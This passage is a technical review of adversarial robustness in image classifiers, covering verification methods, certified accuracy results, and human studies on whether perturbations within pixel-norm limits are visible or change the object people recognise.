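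The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. It starts with each pixel's interval and works through the network layer by layer. As in the calculation at the start of this section, a weighted sum can rise or fall by at most ε times the total of the absolute weights.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small ReLU network with two inputs that makes a convenient example. Let both inputs be 0.5 and ε be 0.1, so each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The first layer then has these bounds:

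| Weighted sum | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Largest movement | Interval | Interval after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ + x₂ | 2.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| −2x₂ | −1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | −1.2 to −0.8 | 0 |
| −x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

We can call the three outputs v₁, v₂ and v₃. The next layer includes the sums 2v₁ − 7v₂ + v₃ and 3v₁ + 6v₂ − 5v₃, which we can treat, for illustration, as the final scores for "dog" and "cat". At the original input, "cat" wins by 7.5 to 5. The cat score minus the dog score is v₁ + 13v₂ − 6v₃. According to the intervals, its lowest possible value is 2 + 0 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is above zero, so this short calculation shows that "cat" wins for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

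The bound of 0.8 is below the true minimum of 1 because it combines v₁ = 2, which requires x₂ = 0.4, with v₃ = 0.2, which requires x₂ = 0.6. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the intervals can become too wide to prove anything.

A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Only the third unit above can be either on or off within the box. When it is off, the cat score leads by 4x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2. When it is on, the lead is 10x₁ − 5x₂, which is at least 1. The true minimum is the smaller of the two, 1. But each such unit may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce 2⁵⁰ cases.

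Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that complete verification, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

Boxes suit interval methods, but other proof methods work more naturally with the 2-norm. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed so that their scores can't change faster than a known rate, called the Lipschitz constant. If the winning score leads by M and the constant is L under the 2-norm, no perturbation with a 2-norm up to M/(√2·L) can change the answer. Computing this guarantee takes only one run of the network.

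Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. It usually gives guarantees in the 2-norm as well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes its guarantees under the infinity norm as inherently small. A 2-norm guarantee translates poorly because the corners of the box lie at a distance of ε√n from its centre. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a guarantee for a 2-norm of 0.5 covers a pixel limit of only about 2.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, and about a quarter of one step for the 299 by 299 photograph.

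### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined bounds with splitting into cases and ran on graphics processors. These tools compute tighter bounds than plain intervals because they track how a unit's value depends on the input.

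The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

These totals do not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. Many of the problems involve small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, which has only five inputs. The benchmark for vision transformers, a common type of image model, uses versions with two or three layers that classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

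Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the limit changes the classification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares several ways to train networks for certified accuracy, and Ladner and colleagues list more recent results. The table gives some of the highest figures from the two papers. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

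| Images | Pixel limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues, ReLU network |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues, SortNet |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |

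SortNet is a network with a known Lipschitz constant. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods based on such constants the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best certified accuracy in the table at this limit is only about 40%.

The networks in the table achieved their results through special training, usually with interval bounds in the loss to keep the bounds narrow. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't produce networks that verifiers can handle. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Their certifiable ReLU network has the same architecture, but its accuracy on unaltered images is almost 20 percentage points lower.

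Even networks trained for verification can take a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six such networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of them (about 5%), including 14% of the checks on one CIFAR-10 network.

### When the attacker minimises the largest change

So far the limit has been fixed in advance. The infinity norm is much less convenient when an attacker wants the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise

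c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞,

where f measures how far the network is from giving the target label and c sets the balance between the two goals. Gradient descent gave very poor results because the second term depends only on the largest entry of δ. Its gradient is zero for all the others, however large they are.

Suppose two entries are 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty pushes only the first one down, so f can push the second one up. After a step they might be 0.49 and 0.50, and the search can keep swapping them indefinitely without making the largest change much smaller. A fixed pixel limit avoids this problem because clipping acts on every entry above the limit at once.

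Carlini and Wagner's remedy works in a similar way. They replaced the infinity norm with a penalty on every entry larger than a threshold τ, adding up the amounts by which the entries exceed it:

c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

The search penalizes every entry of the perturbation above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When τ is 0.45, entries of 0.50 and 0.49 both incur a penalty, so the search pushes both down. Whenever the search finds a perturbation that works with every entry below τ, the program multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that perturbation. It stops when the search can no longer find one. Reaching the attack's CIFAR-10 average of 0.013 takes about 41 reductions.

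This attack found somewhat smaller perturbations than a simpler approach, which takes repeated gradient sign steps with clipping and searches for the lowest limit that works. With random targets, the largest change to any pixel averaged .16 instead of .19 on MNIST, .013 instead of .014 on CIFAR-10, and .006 instead of .01 on ImageNet. However, the attack was about ten times slower.

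## Whether people can see changes within the pixel limit

Changes within the same pixel limit can look very different. With ε = 8, an attacker can lighten a whole photograph by eight steps, cover it with speckles of plus or minus eight, or alter only one patch by eight. All three changes have an infinity norm of 8. Whether people notice them depends on factors the norm doesn't measure, such as what the picture shows at that spot and how large it appears on the screen.

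### Why equal changes are not equally visible

A change of eight steps in pixel value is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass or fur, because strong variation in brightness hides weaker variation of similar fineness in the same place. Vision researchers call this masking.

The colour of a change affects how visible it is, because perceived brightness depends mostly on green light, less on red and least on blue. A common television formula gives them weights of 0.587, 0.299 and 0.114. By this formula, raising only a pixel's blue value by eight steps makes the pixel about one step brighter. The same increase in green alone makes it almost five steps brighter, and raising all three makes it eight steps brighter.

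Whether people notice a change also depends on its spatial pattern. The eye responds mainly to differences between neighbouring points, so a slight, even lightening of a whole picture is easy to miss. Lightening only a square by the same amount creates edges, which attract attention. Speckles create differences between neighbouring points all over the image.

How visible speckles are also depends on how fine they look from where the viewer sits. People are most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and much less sensitive to finer ones. In an experiment in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), viewers looked at images 299 pixels high from about seven picture heights away. At that distance a picture spans about 8 degrees, which gives about 37 pixels per degree. The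 finest possible noise, in which neighbouring pixels alternate, then has about 18 cycles per degree, well beyond the most visible range. If someone enlarged the picture fourfold and viewed it from the same distance, the noise would have between 4 and 5 cycles per degree and be much easier to see, even though the file and its ε would be the same.

### Measuring the just-noticeable difference

Sharif and colleagues asked people to name small altered images. Sen and colleagues, who surveyed the reasons for using pixel norms, later measured the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change that a person reports noticing.

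The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Each photograph had ten perturbation directions, which are patterns of change that participants could gradually strengthen. Eight of them changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising those below 128 and lowering the others.

| Values changed | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | The red value of the central pixel; one red value chosen at random |
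| 288 | The red values of 288 scattered pixels; 288 red values around the animal's eyes; all three colours of 96 scattered pixels; all three colours of a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels |
| 30,603 | All three colours of a central square of 101 by 101 pixels |
| 268,203 | Every value in the image |

The other two directions came from real attacks on the image classifier Inception V3, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other projected gradient descent.

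Each trial began with the original photograph. Participants pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change by one step and the left arrow key to weaken it. They submitted the image when the change became just noticeable, and were not told beforehand what kind of change to expect. In the eight simple directions, they could go up to 128 steps and then give up if they still saw nothing.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials checked attention, using a picture that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They analyzed data only from the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four of these trials.

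People notice some patterns at a smaller maximum change than others on the same photograph, so the infinity norm does not match perception. In the cat photograph, participants noticed the small rectangle at a median of 35 steps and the large square at a median of 12. If the two patterns were equally visible, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 10 trillion experiments. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 steps, though a limit of 8 forbids that change.

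The attack patterns were visible at much lower levels. On the panda, the median just-noticeable change from the fast gradient sign method had a 1-norm of 1,068,581, an average of 3.98 steps per value. The method moves nearly every value by the same amount, so the largest change was probably also about 4 steps. When every value moved towards the middle of the scale, which mostly lowers the contrast, the median was 9.5 steps. Half of the participants would therefore have noticed the attack well below a limit of 8 steps, but most would have missed the loss of contrast at that limit.

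The macaw gave a similar result. The median 2-norm was about 1,049 for projected gradient descent and 4,402 for the change to every value. Those are typical changes of 2.0 and 8.5 steps per value.

These thresholds are probably lower than in ordinary viewing. People used the arrow keys to replace one version with the next in the same place on the screen, and they could go back to the original at any time. Sen and colleagues note that a real inspector may have no original to compare with.

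### The test that rules out every norm

A different norm might have fitted the results better. For the eight simple patterns, which move s values by a steps each, the p-norm has a short formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

When two patterns change the same number of values, s^(1/p) is the same for both at every p, so two just-noticeable changes could have equal norms only if their step sizes were equal. Sen and colleagues could therefore test every positive p at once, without having to choose a p or know the threshold.

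Two patterns on the cat each changed 288 red values. The median threshold was 62 steps when the values were scattered and 37 when they lay around the eyes. No choice of p above 0 can remove this difference, because the norm doesn't depend on where the changed values are. The 0-norm counts changed values regardless of how far they move, so it stayed the same when participants pressed a key to make the same values go from invisible to visible.

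Another comparison kept the number of changed values and the scattered layout the same. On the panda image, the median was 57.5 steps when 288 pixels changed only in red and 31 steps when 96 pixels changed in all three colours. People were more sensitive to changes that affected all three colours of a pixel together.

Under every norm, changing more values should also make a perturbation noticeable at a smaller step size. That was mostly true, but on the panda image, people noticed the change at a median of 6 steps for the large square and 9.5 for the whole image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

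A perfect measure would give the same value for every just-noticeable version of a photograph, so they then looked for the measure whose values varied least, after dividing each value by the photograph's distance from a completely black image. Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm had the least spread. The cat's two median thresholds show why an intermediate norm might do best.

| Norm | Small rectangle, 35 steps | Large square, 12 steps | Larger value divided by smaller |
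|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| 2-norm | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| Infinity norm | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

The 1-norm gives far too much weight to the number of changed values, and the infinity norm gives it none. The two results for this pair would be equal at a p of about 4.4. But the eye and scattered patterns still differ under any p, and Sen and colleagues report that the 3-norm left considerable variation. Their ranking also omits trials in which people gave up, since those have no measured threshold. Many of these involved a single value changed by the full 128 steps, so omitting them probably makes the infinity norm look better than it should.

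The experiment covers only three photographs, all of animals. Three are enough to disprove a general rule, since that takes only one clear counterexample, but too few to establish the 3-norm as a replacement.

### Why detection studies disagree at 8/255

More recent experiments have asked people directly whether an image has been altered, and the results vary widely. Redgrave and Czajka (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds one at a time, and the viewers identified more than 80% of those attacked at 8/255. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, 2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs. One photograph in each pair had been altered to stop image generators from learning the person's face, and the volunteers picked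 it 60.8% of the time at the same limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, 2026) mixed 25 attacked images with 25 clean ones, and viewers flagged 27.4% of the attacked ones.

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Label a single image as perturbed or not | Over 50% | Over 80% | Not tested |
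| Xu and colleagues | Choose the perturbed image in a pair, or answer "the same" | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Label a single image as perturbed or clean | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The percentages in the table do not all measure the same thing. Zhao's viewers correctly labelled 27.4% of the attacked images and 93.1% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of each, they were right about 60% of the time overall, close to Xu's 60.8%. But guessing gives 50% in Zhao's task and about 33% in Xu's, so Xu's volunteers did better relative to guessing.

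Zhao's viewers were also reluctant to call images perturbed. They did so for about 17% of the images at 8/255, although half had been attacked. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, four out of five images were perturbed, and people who sensed this may have been more willing to call an image perturbed. That can't fully explain their high detection rate, because the same people almost always missed changes of 1/255, which they would have caught if they had been calling nearly every image perturbed.

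The third answer in Xu's task, "the same", also makes the scores hard to interpret. It was always wrong, because every pair contained an altered image. If volunteers who saw no difference chose at random among the three answers, a score of 60.8% means that people saw the change in about 41% of pairs. If those volunteers answered "the same" instead, the figure is the full 60.8%. This also weakens the claim by Xu and colleagues that 35% at 4/255 is chance performance, because volunteers who saw no difference and answered "the same" would have scored close to zero.

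Xu's volunteers, who saw the original alongside the attacked image, scored lower than Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who saw one image at a time. Side-by-side viewing should make detection easier, because any difference between the two pictures must come from the perturbation. Practice may have outweighed this advantage. Before starting, Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw a labelled example attacked at 8/255 next to a clean image. They then saw ten birds in five versions each, including the original, so they had many chances to learn what the noise looked like.

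Image size may also have contributed. The bird photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, while Xu and colleagues describe their face images as high-resolution. If both filled the same area of a screen, the bird photographs would have larger pixels, making their noise coarser and easier to see. None of the three task descriptions gives the size at which viewers saw the images.

There is better evidence on how the pattern of the attack affects visibility. In a second study by Zhao and colleagues, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They were told that exactly half were perturbed and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. In fact, all 40 images were perturbed. Because people had to pick half of them, the four percentages would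 have averaged 50 whatever they saw, so the figures can be used to rank the attacks against one another but are not detection rates.

Some of the difference comes from how much of the limit each attack uses. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report an average change per value of about 14 steps for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA, compared with 8 and 10 for the two attacks that people chose least. AnyAttack was chosen far more often than SSA-CWA despite its slightly smaller average change, so here too the arrangement of the changes affected how visible they were.

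The studies do not support calling 8/255 imperceptible, because some people in every study detected the change. A single percentage cannot describe how visible a limit is unless it is reported with the attack, the images and the task.

One alternative is to choose a limit that suits the particular images. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied 40-by-50-pixel images of the bubbles that voters fill in on paper ballots. They set the perturbation size separately for each of six attacks, aiming for changes that would not make a voter looking at the ballot suspect tampering. Attacks limited by the 2-norm and infinity norm worked best on the digital images, but the 1-norm attack was the most effective after printing and scanning.

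### What viewers' ratings show about other measures

Image engineers have many measures for predicting how bad a compressed or noisy picture looks. Fezza and colleagues tested 15 of these measures, along with the 0-norm, 2-norm and infinity norm, on adversarial images. They attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths, which gave 360 images ranging from apparently untouched to badly damaged.

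Eighteen people with no expertise in the subject compared each original image with its attacked copy in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The original was always on the left and the copy on the right. They rated the change from 5, for imperceptible, to 1, for very annoying. Fezza and colleagues averaged the ratings for each image, then fitted a curve to convert each measure's values into predicted ratings. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and average ratings would mean perfect prediction.

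| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Correlation of rank orders | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| 2-norm | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| 0-norm | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| Infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

The infinity norm came last by a wide margin, probably because the attacks spread their changes differently. Some change nearly every value by the same amount, while others make a few large changes and many tiny ones. Two images can therefore have the same largest change but very different total change.

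Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms in general are unsuitable, but their results don't support this for the 2-norm. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, second in the table, is the 2-norm on another scale. It equals 10·log₁₀(255²/m), where m is the average squared change. For images of equal size, a larger 2-norm always means a lower ratio, so both measures put the images in the same order of distortion and have the same rank correlation, 0.958. This is slightly higher than the correlation for SSIM, which was designed to imitate perception. On these images, replacing the infinity norm with the 2-norm would therefore have gained most of the available accuracy without a model of vision.

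High correlations are easier to get when the images range from perfect to ruined, because ruined photographs are easy to distinguish from untouched ones. A measure that does this well may still be unreliable near the point where changes first become visible, which is where limits on attacks are supposed to work.

### SSIM as a limit

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images through small windows, such as squares of 7 by 7 pixels. In each window it compares the average brightness, the contrast and how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. The formula multiplies these three comparisons:

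SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is a window's average value, σ is its standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, which is large when they vary together. The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

SSIM takes masking into account, unlike a norm. Suppose an attack adds noise of plus or minus 8 that is unrelated to the picture. With the usual constants, the score is about 0.51 in a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 2, and about 0.98 in a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 40. Adding 8 to every value in a mid-grey window leaves the score above 0.99.

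An attack can use SSIM by adding a penalty for low similarity to its loss, much as the first attacks penalised the 2-norm. The penalty favours moving changes out of smooth regions. SSIM takes little computation, since it needs only averages over small windows. But clipping alone can't enforce a limit on SSIM, because each value's effect on the score depends on its neighbours, so the program has to search for an image within the limit.

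Sen and colleagues found that SSIM failed the same test as the norms. On the panda, just-noticeable changes from the fast gradient sign method had significantly different scores from those made to every value. This is compatible with the good correlation in the rating experiment, because SSIM can put a wide range of noisy images in roughly the right order and still give two quite different patterns different scores when people first notice them.

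SSIM also shows that the same pixel limit distorts some images more than others. Eddoubi and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.85 (standard deviation 0.07) for their attacks at 8/255, 0.63 (0.12) at 16/255 and 0.47 (0.13) at 32/255. Some images attacked at 16/255 must have scored about as well as the more distorted ones at 8/255.

### Colour-difference formulas

A colour-difference formula works on one pixel at a time. It converts the red, green and blue values to three new numbers, one for lightness and two that together give hue and strength of colour. The conversion is designed so that equal distances between colours look like roughly equal differences. The simplest formula takes the straight-line distance between two colours. A later standard, CIEDE2000, adjusts this distance because the eye is more sensitive to differences in some colours than in others. A difference of about 1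 is near the smallest that people can see between large, flat patches viewed side by side in good light.

An attacker can minimise the total colour difference instead of the 2-norm, which allows larger changes in colours where people are less sensitive to them. Calculating the colour difference takes little more computation than calculating a norm because the conversion is a fixed formula for each pixel. The formula could account for part of the panda result, in which people noticed changes to all three colours sooner than changes to red alone.

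It cannot represent texture or edges, however, because it never compares a pixel with its neighbours. Colour may also matter less than spatial pattern for typical attacks. Fezza and colleagues found that adding colour information to one measure, FSIM, raised its correlation with viewers' ratings only from 0.891 to 0.900.

### Learned measures and attacks on them

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images by running both through a network trained to classify pictures and adding up the weighted differences between their internal features at several layers. The weights are learned from human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean larger differences.

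An attack that limits LPIPS has to run this second network forwards and backwards at every step. If it is about as large as the network under attack, each step takes roughly twice as much computation. There is also no simple formula for projecting an image back within the limit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* used such limits for adversarial training, and the resulting networks also resisted several types of attack not used in training.

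Neither Sen and colleagues nor Fezza and colleagues tested LPIPS, so their results do not show how well it predicts ratings or thresholds for adversarial images. LPIPS scores also vary widely among images within the same pixel limit. For Eddoubi's attacks at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.07, almost as large as the average of 0.09.

Sen and colleagues tested a simpler relative of LPIPS, the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. Its values for equally noticeable changes had a larger spread than those of any other measure they tried. On the macaw, the median distance for a just-noticeable change was 1.8 for changes to scattered red values and 13.6 for changes made by projected gradient descent.

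The attack had been designed to mislead Inception V3, the same network whose features were used for the measure. It changed those features a great deal while changing the picture only a little. Training a defence within a limit based on those features would therefore have excluded perturbations that people could barely see.

An attacker could exploit the opposite error, in which a learned measure gives a low score to a clearly visible change. The measure is itself a neural network with a gradient, so the methods that mislead classifiers can also search for such changes. Norms and colour formulas also miss some visible changes, but their errors follow from short equations that anyone can inspect, while those of a learned measure depend on millions of parameters.

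Newer measures train the network to ignore other kinds of differences. DISTS gives little weight to replacing one patch of grass with another of the same texture, while DreamSim was trained on people's choices about which of two whole pictures was more like a third. Both allow for differences that viewers easily notice but consider unimportant, so they are better suited to judging whether two pictures are alike than to finding the smallest visible change. They are also neural networks, so an attacker who has their parameters can search for errors in the same way.

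## Whether people still name the same object within the pixel limit

The detection experiments show that people can often see changes of 8/255, but they don't show whether those changes affect what people recognise. Recognition matters for robust accuracy because a model's answer counts as right only if it matches the original image's label.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) divides the assumption behind the limit into two claims. The first is that staying within the limit is sufficient for an image to still look like the original, and the second is that it is necessary. If it isn't sufficient, a defender may be training a model to give answers that people would reject. If it isn't necessary, an attacker can go far beyond the limit without changing what people see, and a defence built for the limit may not help.

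### Images altered to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues tested the first claim by asking 99 people to name the objects in small CIFAR-10 images. Each participant saw 25 images, chose one of ten categories for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each participant saw only one kind of image, so they could not compare an altered image with its original.

The researchers picked 100 images that Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified correctly. They attacked each image in two ways, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both attacks used projected gradient descent with an extra adjustment after every step. One adjustment raised the image's SSIM, its structural similarity to the original, to make the change harder to see, and the other lowered it so that the image would mislead people as well as the network.

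| Images | Participants | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 36 | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attack that raised SSIM | 31 | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attack that lowered SSIM | 32 | 36% | 3.04 |

People were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time on the worst images, though guessing would give only 10% accuracy, so they could still make out something. Even the attack designed to preserve the image's appearance lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Both attacks stayed within the same limit of 0.1, so that limit can't guarantee that people will see the same object.

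The limit of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. It comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed pixel values. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to mislead people, though it might also make attacks on the network fail.

They tested two other norms in the same way. For the 0-norm, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, and people's accuracy fell from 95% to 3%. For the 2-norm, they altered CIFAR-10 images by a distance of 6, and accuracy fell from 93% to 57%. A distance of 6 is large, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of only about 1.7.

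### Digits that turn into other digits

On MNIST, changes within the limit of 0.3 that researchers use can change which digit people see. A faint grey stroke may be enough to turn one digit into another. The limit keeps blank and inked pixels on opposite sides of 0.5, but people don't read digits by checking which pixels are above that value.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such cases without using any model. For each digit, their program searched the training images for a similar one with a different label, such as a 7 for a 1. It could rotate, shift, shear or resize the candidates to get a closer match. It then changed each pixel of the original by at most 0.3 to bring it closer to the match.

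Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 21 of the 100 digits altered under the pixel limit, the most common answer differed from the original label. Under a stricter standard requiring 70% agreement, 14 digits had changed, 74 had not, and 12 were undecided. Everyone labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly.

Jacobsen and colleagues then gave the 21 changed digits to six networks. Five kept the old label every time, and the sixth agreed with people on only one digit. Nearly all these answers would count as correct in a test of robust accuracy. A network would have to contradict people on all 21 digits to score 100% at a limit of 0.3.

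Jacobsen and colleagues also give the extreme example of a network that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, depending on whether its value is above or below 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect this network, and it is very robust by the usual test. But they made two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 and that become identical after this step, so the network must give both the same label.

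They also argue that training a network to withstand norm-limited attacks makes this kind of error more likely. Their results under the pixel limit can't support this, because an undefended network also kept the old label on all 21 digits. The evidence from their 0-norm attack is mixed. The undefended network matched people's labels on 54% of the changed digits. A network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched them on only 38%, but one trained under the pixel limit matched them on 56%.

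### Labels that change at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, provide the most direct evidence at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy at that limit, then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that it failed to classify correctly under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 sorted the attacked images into the ten categories and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered originals.

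Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The attack had made a horse, for example, look like another animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

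On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that the researchers had predicted for networks by extrapolating from many training runs.

The figure of 727 is a rough estimate, because there were few raters and the human ones belonged to the research team. The definition of an invalid image also doesn't account for how well people identified the original. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to name even unaltered. The reported drop in accuracy implies that the three people missed more than a tenth of the originals, and the network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 without any attack. Some of the 727 were therefore probably unclear from the start.

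However, the attacks were designed to fool the network, not the raters. An attack designed to mislead people, like the one that lowered SSIM, might change more of the raters' labels within the same limit. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 90% figure does not measure human performance under such an attack.

In a less formal demonstration at a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed an audience two images altered within 8/255 and offered a short list of possible labels (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the attacked model had. Fort gives no head count, and two selected images can't show how often this happens. Fort also helped devise the defence under attack, which looks better if people make the same mistakes.

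Both sets of images came from attacks on unusually robust models, which probably matters because an attack on an ordinary network can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust network is less sensitive to many of those patterns, so the attacks that still work may have to alter the visible object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which people were more easily misled by images made by attacking a network trained for robustness. If this explanation is right, the standard limit becomes less suitable as defences improve, because a growing share of the remaining "errors" will come from images whose correct labels have changed.

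### When perturbations sway people's choices

Perturbations can influence people without changing an image's label. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images designed to mislead several models also misled people who saw them only briefly. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls the effect statistically significant but small. Borji adds that the perturbations were visible, that other distortions such as blur might have had the same effect, and that later studies reached conflicting results. Sharif and colleagues note that the perturbations were also larger than usual.

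Bartoldson and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2023 by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which adversarial images misled people at higher resolutions than CIFAR-10 or under other norms. They add that images made from ordinary networks mislead people only when viewing time is short, but that people may misname images made from robust networks even after a long look.

A perturbation can influence viewers slightly without making the label wrong. If an attack lowers the share of people who say "cat" from 95% to 90%, any sensible rule would still label the picture "cat". Only images that people misname even when they have plenty of time to look count against the claim that labels stay the same.

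Together, these studies suggest that most but not all CIFAR-10 images keep their label within a limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how often labels change on larger images, including those in ImageNet.

### Rotations, shifts and other large changes

The second claim, that people name the same object only if the pixel change is small, is much easier to disprove. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the edge of a dark object against a light wall, with values 30, 30, 220, 220. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right gives 30, 30, 30, 220. The third value falls by 190, almost 24 times the limit of 8, but the object looks the same. A one-pixel shift stays within the limit only if neighbouring values are nearly equal everywhere, as in a smooth sky.

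Sharif and colleagues measured how far two altered images were from their originals. The images came from an attack by Engstrom and colleagues (2017), which misleads networks by slightly rotating and shifting an image. One network classified a rotated dog as a cat and a rotated horse as a truck, while people still see a dog and a horse. The table shows the distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

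| Norm | Distance in the two examples | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | At least 3,010 values | 3,072 values |
| 2-norm | At least 15.83 | 55.43 |
| Infinity norm | At least 0.87 | 1 |

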